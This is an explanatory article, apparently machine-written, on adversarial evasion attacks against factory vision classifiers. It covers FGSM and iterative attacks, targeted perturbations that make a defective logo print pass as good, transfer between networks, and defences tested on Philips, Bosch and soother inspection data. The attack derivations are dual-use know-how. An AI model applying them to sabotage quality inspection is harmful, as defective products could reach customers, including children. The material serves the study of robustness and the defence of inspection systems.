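# Adversarial evasion attacks on industrial machine vision, and whether explanation methods help detect them

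## How does a factory vision classifier work, and what is an evasion attack?

Automated visual inspection uses cameras and software to decide whether a manufactured part meets its quality standard. Factories use it to check solder joints, fuel injectors, printed logos and many other products. In recent systems, the software is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Engineers collect images of good and defective parts, label each one, and run a training procedure that adjusts the network until its outputs mostly match the labels.

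Such networks can change their answer when an image is altered too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers had shown something similar in spam filters by 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute such changes for neural networks, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). An image deliberately altered to change the network's answer is called an adversarial example, and using one against a trained network is an evasion attack. On a production line, a successful attack could send a defective part to a customer or a good part to scrap.

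### The logo station at Drachten

Philips makes shavers in Drachten, in the Netherlands, where pad-printing machines put the company logo on them. *Active Learning and Novel Model Calibration Measurements for Automated Visual Inspection* (Rožanec, Bizjak and colleagues, 2022) describes two known printing defects. A double print has the whole logo twice, with more or less overlap. An interrupted print has small areas without pigment that resemble scratches. In manual inspection, operators spend several seconds handling, inspecting and labelling each product. *Active Learning for Automated Visual Inspection of Manufactured Products* (2021) estimates that automation could speed up this process by more than 40%.

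*Towards Robustifying Image Classifiers against the Perils of Adversarial Attacks* (Anastasiou, Karagiorgou et al., 2022) describes an automated inspection station. The printer triggers the inspection system after printing each logo. A lamp and a reflection box light every product the same way, a camera photographs it, and an industrial server runs the network on the image. The line then sends the product on to assembly or discards it.

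Camera images are processed before they reach the network. Anastasiou and colleagues converted the logo images to black and white using Otsu's threshold, which picks a cut-off from the spread of brightness in each image. They then scaled the pixel values to lie between 0 and 1. Cameras commonly store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so scaling often just means dividing by 255, as *SolderNet* (Gunraj, Guerrier and colleagues, 2022) did with pictures of solder joints. One grey level is then 1/255, or about 0.004.

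Philips staff gathered the historical training images by hand. The logo collection has 2,700 images of good prints, 244 of double prints and 620 of interrupted prints, all from one type of product. An engineer trains the network on a separate server, away from the production line, and then manually copies the model to the industrial server.

Other stations are more elaborate. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) describes one that Bosch runs in series production for fuel injector needles. A motor turns each needle through 18 positions while two cameras take 36 images. Two networks process the images, and the software then applies the factory's written acceptance rules on the size, position and number of defects. For solder joints, Gunraj and colleagues propose adding a third outcome to pass and reject,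 in which a person reviews the joints the network is unsure about. This does not catch errors the network makes with high confidence, because those joints are not sent for review.

### Inside the network

The classifier at Drachten is a convolutional neural network (CNN). Newer designs exist, but *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) describes CNNs as a strong and widely used baseline, well suited to small defects and repetitive textures.

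A CNN's input is an image *x*, which is a grid of numbers. Anastasiou and colleagues modelled their test network on the one at the station and used logo images of 220 by 360 pixels, or 79,200 numbers. The network's first layer has 16 filters, each a three-by-three grid of numbers. The software places each filter over one patch of the image after another, multiplies the nine pixel values by the matching filter numbers, and adds up the products.

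A filter might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. The sum is zero on a uniform surface and large where dark plastic meets a bright letter to its right. Sliding the filter over the whole image produces a map of where such edges occur. The network then sets negative values to zero and keeps only the largest value in each two-by-two block, which halves the map's width and height. Deeper networks repeat these steps many times, and their later filters respond to combinations of earlier patterns, such as two outlines of a letter side by side.

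A last layer combines the maps into one raw score per class, here good, double print and interrupted print. A function called softmax turns the raw scores *z* into class probabilities *p*, positive numbers that add up to 1:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, for example, become 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and the network's answer is the class with the highest value. These values are only loosely probabilities. Rožanec and colleagues stress that they first need calibrating, so that about nine in ten prints with a score of 0.9 for "good" really are good.

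Nobody picks the filter numbers by hand. They belong to the network's weights, written θ, and training sets them. For this it needs a single number that measures how wrong an answer is, the loss *L*. The usual choice for classifiers, and the one in the Philips tests, is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true label *y*:

*L*(θ, *x*, *y*) = −ln *p*ᵧ

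If the print in the example is in fact good, the loss is 0.07. If it is a double print, the loss is 3.07.

A gradient is a list of slopes. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights has one slope for each weight, which measures how fast *L* rises as that weight grows. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the layers. Training then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process over the whole collection of images.

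The same algorithm can hold the weights fixed and find the slopes for the pixels instead. These slopes make up the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓ*L*. A logo image has 79,200 of them. A slope of 0.2 at one pixel means that brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by only about 0.002. But an attacker can change every pixel at once, each in the direction that raises the loss, and the small increases add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which does this in a single step.

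### What counts as an evasion attack

An evasion attack replaces *x* with an altered image *x* + δ so that a trained network gives a wrong output. The attacker touches neither θ nor the training data. The change δ is the perturbation, and its budget ε is the most by which any one pixel may change:

|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel *i*

Interpreting a value of ε requires knowing the scale of the pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 2/255 lets each pixel change by up to two grey levels, while a budget of 0.3 allows a change of up to 76. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that images with 8 bits per pixel discard all detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should give the same answer when every change is smaller than that.

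Where the attacker makes the change also matters. Anastasiou and colleagues perturbed the images after preprocessing, so in their tests *x* is the array that goes into the network. If an attacker altered the camera picture instead, the change would have to survive the threshold step, which erases nearly every alteration that leaves a pixel on the same side of the cut-off.

Unlike evasion, poisoning involves tampering with the training data or the model itself, so that the network is already faulty when it reaches the line. Vassilev and colleagues place poisoning at the training stage and evasion once the model is in operation. At Drachten, a poisoner would target the stored images on the training server, while an evasion attacker would target the camera or the industrial server. Anastasiou and colleagues assume that an intruder could reach any of these through a software vulnerability.

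Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, and can compute ∇ₓ*L* directly. An intruder on the industrial server at Drachten might gain this knowledge, because the model file is stored there. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the model's internals but can send it many images and use the outputs to construct adversarial examples. Vassilev and colleagues note that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute network, attack that, and try the resulting images on the real target. This often works, because adversarial examples tend to transfer from one network to another. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's design without its weights.

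In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to get any wrong class, while in a targeted attack they try to get a particular one. The difference is small for a good logo print, since either wrong class gets the product discarded. It matters much more for a double print, because an untargeted attack may only change "double print" to "interrupted print", and the line still discards the shaver. To get a bad print through, the attacker has to make the classifier output "good".

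### Counting mistakes

Accuracy is the share of all images that the network classifies correctly. It can be misleading in inspection because defects are rare, and they become rarer as the manufacturing process improves. *Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence Architecture for Industry 5.0 Applications* (2022) describes this trend for the Philips prints. If one shaver in a thousand has a bad logo, a program that passes every shaver is 99.9% accurate but catches no defects.

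Two other counts are more informative. An escape is a defective part that inspection passes as good. A false reject, or overkill in the electronics industry, is a good part that inspection discards. Krishnaraj and Chopade tested the Bosch station on 380 needles, with these results for the complete system:

| | Passed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good needles | 246 | 30 (false rejects) | 276 |
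| Defective needles | 0 (escapes) | 104 | 104 |
| Total | 246 | 134 | 380 |

The accuracy is 350 out of 380, or 92.1%. The escape rate is the share of defective parts that pass, here 0 out of 104, although a sample of that size cannot rule out a true rate of nearly 3%. The false reject rate is the share of good parts that the line discards, here 30 out of 276, or 10.9%. When Krishnaraj and Chopade removed the acceptance rules and rejected a needle for any finding by the networks, false rejects rose to 159 and accuracy fell to 58.2%, with still no escapes.

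So accuracy can fall sharply without any defective part getting through. Many attack experiments chart accuracy, as Anastasiou and colleagues do in their figures, but a factory cannot tell from accuracy alone whether an attack would have made it ship bad products or scrap good ones.

Published error rates also need careful reading because their denominators vary. Gunraj and colleagues divide both escapes and overkill by the total number of joints, which gives their most accurate network rates of 3.9% and 5.0%. About 61% of their images showed defects, so the network passed roughly 6% of the defective joints and rejected 13% of the good ones. The meaning of "false positive" varies too. Krishnaraj and Chopade use it for a good part that the system rejects, while *A Novel Strategy for Improving Robustness in Computer Vision Manufacturing Defect Detection* (2023) uses it for a defective part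 that the system passes.

On a fast line, even a low rate of false rejects can produce a large number of them. The electronics inspection system in *DVQI* (2023) had an overkill rate of 0.11% over 5.7 million components, or about 6,000 good components rejected.

Unlike the classifier, an attack detector labels each incoming image as attacked or clean, regardless of the part's condition. Its detection rate is the share of attacked images it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of clean images it flags. On a line that inspects 10,000 products a day without any attack, a false alarm rate of 1% stops 100 of them needlessly. Both rates depend on the detector's threshold, the suspicion score above which it raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean images.

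The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a detector's performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. If three attacked images score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the attacked image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Rožanec and colleagues chose the AUROC to rate their defect classifiers because it does not depend on how common each class is. This is also a drawback for a factory, because a detector with a high AUROC may still raise too many false alarms at any threshold that catches most attacks.

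### Why explanations looked promising

Explanation methods score how much each part of an image contributed to an output. In *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning for Visual Inspection*, Rožanec, Montini and colleagues (2023) value these methods as a way to check whether a prediction rests on sound evidence. If an attack has made the network classify a double print as good, the evidence might look wrong. For example, the highest scores might be on bare plastic instead of on the logo.

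## How does the fast gradient sign method make a classifier err?

An attacker who can compute the gradient wants to find the perturbation δ that raises the loss most while changing no pixel by more than ε. Trying every perturbation is infeasible, because even choosing only between +ε and −ε at each of a logo image's 79,200 pixels allows 2 to the power of 79,200 combinations. FGSM treats the loss as a linear function of the pixels, so it can find a perturbation in one calculation.

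### The derivation

Let *g*ᵢ be the slope of the loss at pixel *i*, which is one entry in the gradient ∇ₓ*L*. For small changes,

*L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ≈ *L*(θ, *x*, *y*) + Σᵢ *g*ᵢδᵢ

The first term on the right doesn't depend on δ, so the attacker only has to make the sum as large as possible. The budget limits each pixel separately, which means that the best δᵢ for one pixel has nothing to do with the others. If the slope is positive, the attacker brightens the pixel by the full ε. If it is negative, the attacker darkens it by the full ε. Either way the pixel adds ε|*g*ᵢ| to the loss. This gives the formula of Goodfellow and colleagues for the attacked image *x*′:

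*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(θ, *x*, *y*))

Suppose the loss has slopes of 0.2, −0.05 and 0.001 with respect to three pixels, and ε is 0.01. The attack changes the pixels by +0.01, −0.01 and +0.01, and the loss should rise by 0.01 × 0.251, or about 0.0025. The last pixel changes as much as the first, although its slope is 200 times smaller, because ε limits each pixel separately and changing one doesn't reduce how much the others can change. The attacker then clips the result to valid pixel values, so a pixel raised from 0.995 becomes 1 instead of 1.005. The attack needs only one backward pass through the network.

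In the targeted version, the attacker picks a class *t* and lowers the loss for that label:

*x*′ = *x* − ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(θ, *x*, *t*))

An attacker who wanted to get a double print past the station at Drachten would set *t* to "good". Without a target, an attack often produces the easiest mistake. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of confusing Siberian huskies with Alaskan malamutes. If the network has only two classes, such as pass and reject, the targeted and untargeted formulas give the same image, because lowering the probability of one class raises that of the other.

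### Why tiny changes add up

The effect is easiest to see in a classifier that computes one linear score, *s* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, and passes the part if *s* is positive. The slope of the score with respect to each pixel *x*ᵢ is its weight *w*ᵢ, so the attacker lowers the score by moving every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight. The score then falls by ε Σᵢ |*w*ᵢ|.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. Let the mean absolute weight be 0.001 and the budget 2/255, or two grey levels. The attack then moves the score by

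(2/255) × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 1.18

If the score before the attack is 1 and a softmax-like function converts scores into probabilities, the classifier assigns a 73% probability to the part being good. The attack lowers the score to −0.18 and the probability to 45%, so the line rejects the part.

Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by the same two grey levels. About half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, and they nearly cancel. The average effect is zero. The typical size of what remains is the standard deviation, ε√(Σᵢ *w*ᵢ²). With weights that all have the same magnitude, this is

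(2/255) × 0.001 × √150,528 ≈ 0.003

The attack is about 388 times as strong as the noise, though both change every input by the same amount. In the attack, all *n* contributions have the same sign, so their sum grows in proportion to *n*. The noise has random signs, so the variances add up and the standard deviation grows only with √*n*. The ratio between the two is therefore √*n*, which is about 281 for a logo image and 28 for a picture of 28 by 28 pixels. Unequal weights make the ratio somewhat smaller, but it still grows with √*n* as long as the spread of the weights stays similar.

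*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, gives the size of the change needed to flip a linear classifier's decision. The score reaches zero when every input has moved by |*s*| / Σᵢ |*w*ᵢ|, which in the example is 1/150.5, or about 1.7 grey levels. The textbook adds that the altered image is an adversarial example only if its true class is unchanged, so the original image must lie further from the true boundary between the classes than from the classifier's boundary.

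Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear case on a classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 64 grey levels. That is a large perturbation, but people can still read the digits, which are essentially black and white, like the thresholded logos at Drachten.

They then tried the same formula on neural networks. With the same budget on all ten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in these answers. GoogLeNet, a much larger network for photographs, changed its answer on an example image when each pixel moved by the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

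### When one step is not enough

FGSM is exact for a linear score, but a neural network's loss is curved. As the pixels change, some filter outputs drop below zero and the network sets them to zero, while others become positive again, and the slopes change each time. The gradient at *x* therefore describes the loss only near *x*. If the loss rises for the first three grey levels in some direction and then falls, an attack that goes straight to eight grey levels will overshoot the peak.

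The obvious remedy is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced this as the basic iterative method:

*x*₀ = *x*,  *x*ₖ₊₁ = clip(*x*ₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*(θ, *x*ₖ, *y*)))

The clip function keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid range. The step size α was one grey level, and the attack took about 1.25 steps per grey level of the budget ε, so a budget of 8/255 took ten steps.

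Later that year, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, measured what the steps gain. They attacked Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. Some of the attacks were untargeted, and others aimed at the class that the network considered least likely. The figures are the share of images that it still classified correctly:

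| Attack | Clean images | ε = 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| One step, least likely class | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Several steps, least likely class | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Increasing the budget eightfold made FGSM only four percentage points more effective. A single step towards the least likely class was slightly less effective at 16/255 than at 8/255, which would be expected if the step overshoots. Taking several steps towards that class made nearly every answer wrong, but the extra steps helped much less when the attack had no target. FGSM brings accuracy close to zero at a budget of 128/255, but the same researchers note in their earlier paper that people can't recognize such images either.

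In *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability*, Nur and Sadat (2024) found a similar gap on a newer network, EfficientNetV2B0. On selected ImageNet photographs, FGSM cut its accuracy from 89.94% to 58.73%, and the basic iterative method cut it to 45.50%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure. It is called "descent" because it descends the negative of the loss, and "projected" because it returns each pixel to the allowed range. The main difference is that PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget instead of from *x*. The attacker can run it several times from different starting points and keep the best result.

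In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images to test whether runs get stuck on different minor peaks in the loss. The runs ended in many different places, about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, but with very similar losses. From this, the researchers conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD. They could not rule out isolated higher peaks, which this kind of search would miss.

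PGD matters most for measuring how robust a network is. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It was 87.3% accurate on clean images. At an attack budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, so testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness. At small budgets the two attacks can reduce accuracy by similar amounts, because the loss is often nearly linear over short distances.

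FGSM can also fail when adversarial examples exist nearby because the network's gradient is uninformative, a problem researchers call gradient masking. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) found it in a version of Inception v3 whose training had included one-step attacks. The paper compared the directions of one-step and multi-step perturbations, using a measure that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.13 for the ordinary network and 0.02 for the specially trained one. The loss around the specially trained network's images had steeper slopes on average than the ordinary network's, but it curved so sharply that the slope at an image poorly predicted the loss further away. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient made the one-step attack much stronger, on ordinary networks as well.

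### Attacks that search for the smallest change

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and maximize the loss. Other attacks minimize something else:

- DeepFool minimizes the length of the perturbation. At each step it approximates the boundaries between classes by straight ones, and moves the image to the nearest, until the answer changes.
- NewtonFool minimizes the probability of the class that the network originally chose. It uses Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations with slopes, to choose the size of each small step.
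- The Carlini-Wagner attack minimizes a weighted sum of the perturbation's length and a penalty that stays positive until the network gives the wrong answer, optionally by a set margin.

Length here usually means Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. A few pixels may therefore change a lot, and the length is not comparable with ε.

### How strength depends on the model and the settings

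*Testing the limits* (Zarras et al., 2025) compared FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on five networks, running each attack five times. The table gives some of the results for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The attack columns show the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Network | Digits: clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | Clothing: clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD |
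|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 92% | −68 | −33 | 87% | −54 | −24 |
| LeNet | 91% | −11 | −1 | 82% | −43 | −25 |
| Simple CNN | 96% | −84 | −86 | 89% | −64 | −45 |
| MobileNetV2 | 96% | −8 | −3 | 84% | −65 | −75 |
| VGG11 | 96% | −4 | −15 | 87% | −60 | −74 |

With the same FGSM settings, one network lost 4 percentage points of accuracy on the digits and another lost 84, although both had been 96% accurate. The networks' ranking also changed with the images. VGG11, which Zarras et al. describe as the most resilient to FGSM, was the most resilient only on the digits. On clothing it lost 60 points, more than the much simpler LeNet. A published result for a network design is therefore weak evidence of how the same design will do on solder joints or logos.

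Some of the differences come from the attacks' settings. Although PGD is the stronger attack, it did less damage than FGSM in six of the table's ten comparisons, which suggests that its steps were too few or too small. Zarras et al. acknowledge that they used fixed settings rather than tuning them to each network. The results on their third set of images, CIFAR-10, need even more caution. MobileNetV2 lost only 3 percentage points of accuracy to FGSM there, but it was only 18% accurate before the attack, and guessing among ten classes gives 10%.

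Podder and Ghosh (2024), in *Impact of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, show how misleading a comparison between attacks can be. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 10% under FGSM, 2% under the basic iterative method, 1.4% under PGD and 1% under DeepFool, but 97.7% under Carlini-Wagner. Carlini-Wagner is reputed to be among the strongest attacks and has no fixed cap on how much it changes an image, so its failure probably reflects the settings and not the network. DeepFool's success is equally doubtful, because it is meant to find a small change but, judging by the paper's image quality scores, altered the images about ten times as much as FGSM did. PGD altered them nearly three times as much.

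The budget ε an attack needs varies just as widely. Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values*, adjusted ε for each set of images so that the changes were barely visible, or only slightly visible for digits. Using the Kurakin version of FGSM, they made a large network mistake cats for dogs or dogs for cats in 98% of cases with ε = 0.01 (about 2.5 grey levels). With ε = 0.2 (51 grey levels), a small network for animal faces erred in only 52% of cases, and one for digits erred in 34%.

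Some of these attacks made the network more confident in the right answer, which Mollard and colleagues attribute to gradient masking. They propose an attack that replaces the gradient with SHAP values, an explanation method's estimates of how much each pixel contributed to the output. This attack did better than FGSM on three of the four image sets, reaching 60% on the digits, but worse on the cats and dogs, at 89%.

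### Transfer between networks

An attacker who works from a substitute network depends on transfer. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer among four related networks. They attacked 1,000 photographs with a budget of 16/255 and counted how many of the images that fooled the network they were made for also fooled another. Depending on the pair of networks, the share was 47% to 59% for FGSM, 30% to 46% for the basic iterative method, and only 9% to 15% for several steps towards the least likely class.

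This reverses the order of strength in the white-box tests. The attack that almost always fooled its own network was the worst at fooling others, possibly because repeated steps fit the perturbation too closely to one set of weights. An intruder who has copied the model file would choose an iterative attack, while an outsider with a substitute network may do better with FGSM. The outsider also has a reason to use a larger perturbation. When Kurakin and colleagues doubled the maximum perturbation from 8/255 to 16/255, the number of images that fooled the original network rose by less than 1%, but the number that transferred rose by more than 20%.

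Images made to attack one model can fool another more often than a direct attack does when the target's gradient is uninformative. Tramèr and colleagues attacked their specially trained Inception v3 with one step computed from its own gradient, and the model misclassified 26.6% of the images. It misclassified 36.3% of the images made to attack an ordinary Inception v4.

Combining several networks doesn't solve the problem either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on handwritten digits and averaged their answers. Together, the networks misclassified 91.1% of FGSM images designed against all twelve and 87.9% of those designed against just one.

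### Why do such images exist?

An early idea was that deep networks are extremely non-linear and leave tiny pockets of wrong answers close to almost every normal image. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) points out that this does not explain why a classifier would have such pockets. The idea also fits poorly with the transfer of adversarial examples between networks, since there is no reason for separately trained networks to have pockets in the same places.

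Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks are instead too linear. Designers choose components that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train, and a linear function of many inputs is vulnerable for the reasons given above. When they moved an image steadily along the FGSM direction, the network's raw scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε. They suggested that transfer occurs because networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier. To test this, they gave a simple linear classifier the images they had made for a deeper network. When both models misclassified an image, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

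*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly. A piecewise-linear network divides its input space into many regions, and its output is exactly linear within each one. The paper's method finds every region that a line between two images crosses. An image and its FGSM version lay in different regions, and the line between them crossed more regions than lines in random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. That seems too strong, because a line can cross many regions whose slopes hardly differ. But together with the poor agreement between one-step and multi-step directions, the result shows that linearity is at best an approximation. The approximation explains why FGSM works as often as it does, but not why training produces these particular slopes.

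In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) look for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the mean of *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive, meaning that it agrees with the label on average. It is robust if the mean stays positive after an attacker makes the worst change to each image that the budget allows. Many features may be useful without being robust. On a logo, such a feature might be a faint texture that double prints share and no inspector would notice. Training rewards a network for using it, and an attacker can then erase or imitate it with a small perturbation.

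Their main experiment used CIFAR-10. They took a picture of, say, a dog, perturbed it slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this to the whole training set, so that to a person almost every label looked wrong. Then they trained a new network on these pictures, and it classified normal, correctly labelled pictures with good accuracy. Only the perturbation connected the dog picture with the label "cat", so it must have contained something that is also present in real pictures of cats. This would also explain transfer, because separate networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same features.

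Later work has narrowed this account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that the fragile features are much less useful under training methods that don't rely on labels. Ilyas and colleagues had themselves noted that adversarial examples could have other causes.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) divided adversarial perturbations into two kinds. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same design but different random starting weights. If a perturbation also changed the average output of these four, they took it to have altered a predictive feature. If the average barely changed, they called the perturbation a bug, meaning that it exploited a flaw in one particular set of weights. Bugs made up a sizeable share of the successful attacks at small perturbation budgets, while at larger budgets most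 attacks altered features.

The two kinds also differ in how well they survive ordinary changes to the image. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to images attacked with a budget of 16/255. Ordinary PGD images kept the attacker's label 95% of the time, while images built not to transfer went back to their original label 86% of the time.

This fits the earlier finding that attacks transfer better between networks when the perturbation budget is larger. An attacker who must keep the changes very small is more likely to exploit a bug specific to one network. The attacker then needs the weights of the network used on the production line, because a substitute trained on similar pictures will have different bugs.

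## How far does accuracy fall on real inspection images?

Most of the networks in the previous section classified animals, clothing or handwritten digits. Attacks on pictures of manufactured parts have had effects ranging from a slight loss of accuracy to a complete reversal, in which good parts scored as more defective than bad ones.

### Shaver caps and logo prints

Anastasiou and colleagues attacked classifiers for two Philips products. One dataset contains the 3,564 logo prints described earlier. The other contains 592 images of a decorative cap for the centre of a shaving head, of which 203 show good caps, 198 show caps with flow lines and 191 show caps with marks. Good caps and caps with flow lines look very similar. To bring out the differences, the researchers adjusted the exposure and computed a histogram of oriented gradients, which describes an image by the directions of its edges.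 The cap network resembled the logo network, but its first layer had 8 filters instead of 16.

The ten attacks came from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library. Seven of them use gradients: FGSM, the basic iterative method, PGD, DeepFool, NewtonFool and two versions of Carlini-Wagner. Of the other three, one changes random squares of the image, one shifts and rotates it, and one looks for a single perturbation that works on many images.

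When the networks had to choose between two classes, the gradient attacks cut accuracy sharply on the caps but only slightly on the logos. With three classes, PGD and the basic iterative method reduced accuracy on the logos more than the other attacks did, while NewtonFool and Carlini-Wagner had little effect. Anastasiou and colleagues report the accuracies only in charts and do not make clear what the two classes were. They call them "usual" and "malicious", and at one point define them as clean and attacked images. A network trained only on clean images could not have learned that distinction, so the classes were probably good and defective parts.

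Thresholding may have helped protect the logo network. It turns a gap in the pigment into a block of pixels that differ from a good print by the full range, 0 to 1, so a perturbation may have to be large to hide the gap. The flaws on the caps are much fainter. The logo network also had six times as many training images.

The mix of classes is a less reassuring explanation for high accuracy under attack. About 76% of the logo images show good prints, so a network that passed every image would stay about 76% accurate under any attack. A network can therefore stay accurate under attack because it barely responds to its input. The two products differed in all these ways at once, so it is impossible to separate their effects.

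The attack settings are hard to reconcile with the sample images. The listed FGSM budget is ε = 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to turn any pixel fully black or white. After clipping, each pixel would depend only on the sign of its loss gradient, and the part would no longer be visible. Yet Anastasiou and colleagues describe the change in their FGSM samples as slight. Both could be true if most gradients were exactly zero, because FGSM leaves those pixels unchanged. Gradients can be zero when a network's confidence is so high that its computed loss rounds to zero.

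PGD had a budget of 0.3, or 76 grey levels, and left the sample logo noisy, discoloured and hard to recognize. The square attack had the same budget and made a cap hard to recognize, but lowered the classifier's accuracy only a little. Anyone looking at these images would notice the damage, so we can learn little from them about attacks too small to see.

Anastasiou and colleagues also tested four filters that process an image before it reaches the network:

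- Feature squeezing reduces the number of brightness levels.
- JPEG compression discards fine detail.
- Spatial smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.
- Total variation minimization drops some pixels at random and rebuilds a smoother image from the rest.

On average, adversarial training recovered more accuracy than the filters, but no defence was best against every attack. Feature squeezing had little chance of working because it was set to keep 256 brightness levels, as many as an ordinary camera image has. Reducing the thresholded logos to two levels would have erased any perturbation smaller than 0.5.

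Adversarial training teaches a network to give an attacked image the same label as its clean version, so the network does not flag the attack. To detect attacks, Anastasiou and colleagues built a "multiclass discriminator", a network with a clean and an attacked version of each class. For the logos, the original classes are good, double print and interrupted print. The discriminator performed well on caps attacked with PGD. Under NewtonFool and Carlini-Wagner, which usually change an image much less, accuracy remained far below its original level.

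Even the good results are weak evidence that the discriminator would work in a factory. Each experiment trained and tested the discriminator on the same attack, so the results don't show whether it can detect unfamiliar ones. The logos may also have made detection too easy, because a thresholded image should contain only black and white, so grey pixels alone would reveal an attack. Finally, the attacks targeted the original classifier, whereas a real attacker could also compute gradients for the discriminator.

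### Soothers

Rožanec, Montini and colleagues (2023), in *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning*, describe tests on the upper part of a baby's soother, where a missed defect could harm a child. The tests were part of STAR, an EU research project on artificial intelligence in manufacturing, and used the same toolbox. The researchers tested four attacks in separate experiments, with classifiers that were 93% to 98% accurate on clean images. Accuracy fell below 30% under FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, but only to 84% under NewtonFool.

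Feature squeezing, JPEG compression and spatial smoothing each restored accuracy to 98% against DeepFool, while total variation minimization failed. All four filters failed against FGSM and PGD. Adversarial training was the most effective defense across the attacks, though Rožanec and colleagues give no accuracy for it in the text.

The success against DeepFool probably has more to do with the attack than with the filters, because DeepFool stops as soon as the answer changes. In the Philips tests on caps and logos, it was set to overshoot the boundary between classes by only a millionth of the distance. If the soother tests used a similar setting, almost any processing could have moved the image back across. FGSM and PGD use much more of their budget and can push an image well past the boundary. An attacker who expected a filter could also set DeepFool to overshoot further.

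The description of the soother tests omits ε, the number of images and the split between good and defective parts, so we can't tell how many defective soothers would have passed inspection.

### Detectors that learn only from good parts

Factories often have plenty of pictures of good parts but few of each defect. Anomaly detectors suit this situation because they learn what good parts look like and flag anything different. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, Khan and Krawczyk (2025) attacked an anomaly detector that needs only a handful of pictures of good parts. They used three public collections of industrial images, MVTec-AD, VisA and MPDD, covering 33 categories in total.

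The detector relies on DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network that needs no further training for this task. DINOv2 divides an image into 1,024 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. The detector stores the patches from the good examples, then measures the distance between each patch in a new image and the most similar stored patch. The image's anomaly score is the average of the largest 1% of these distances, so about ten patches determine it.

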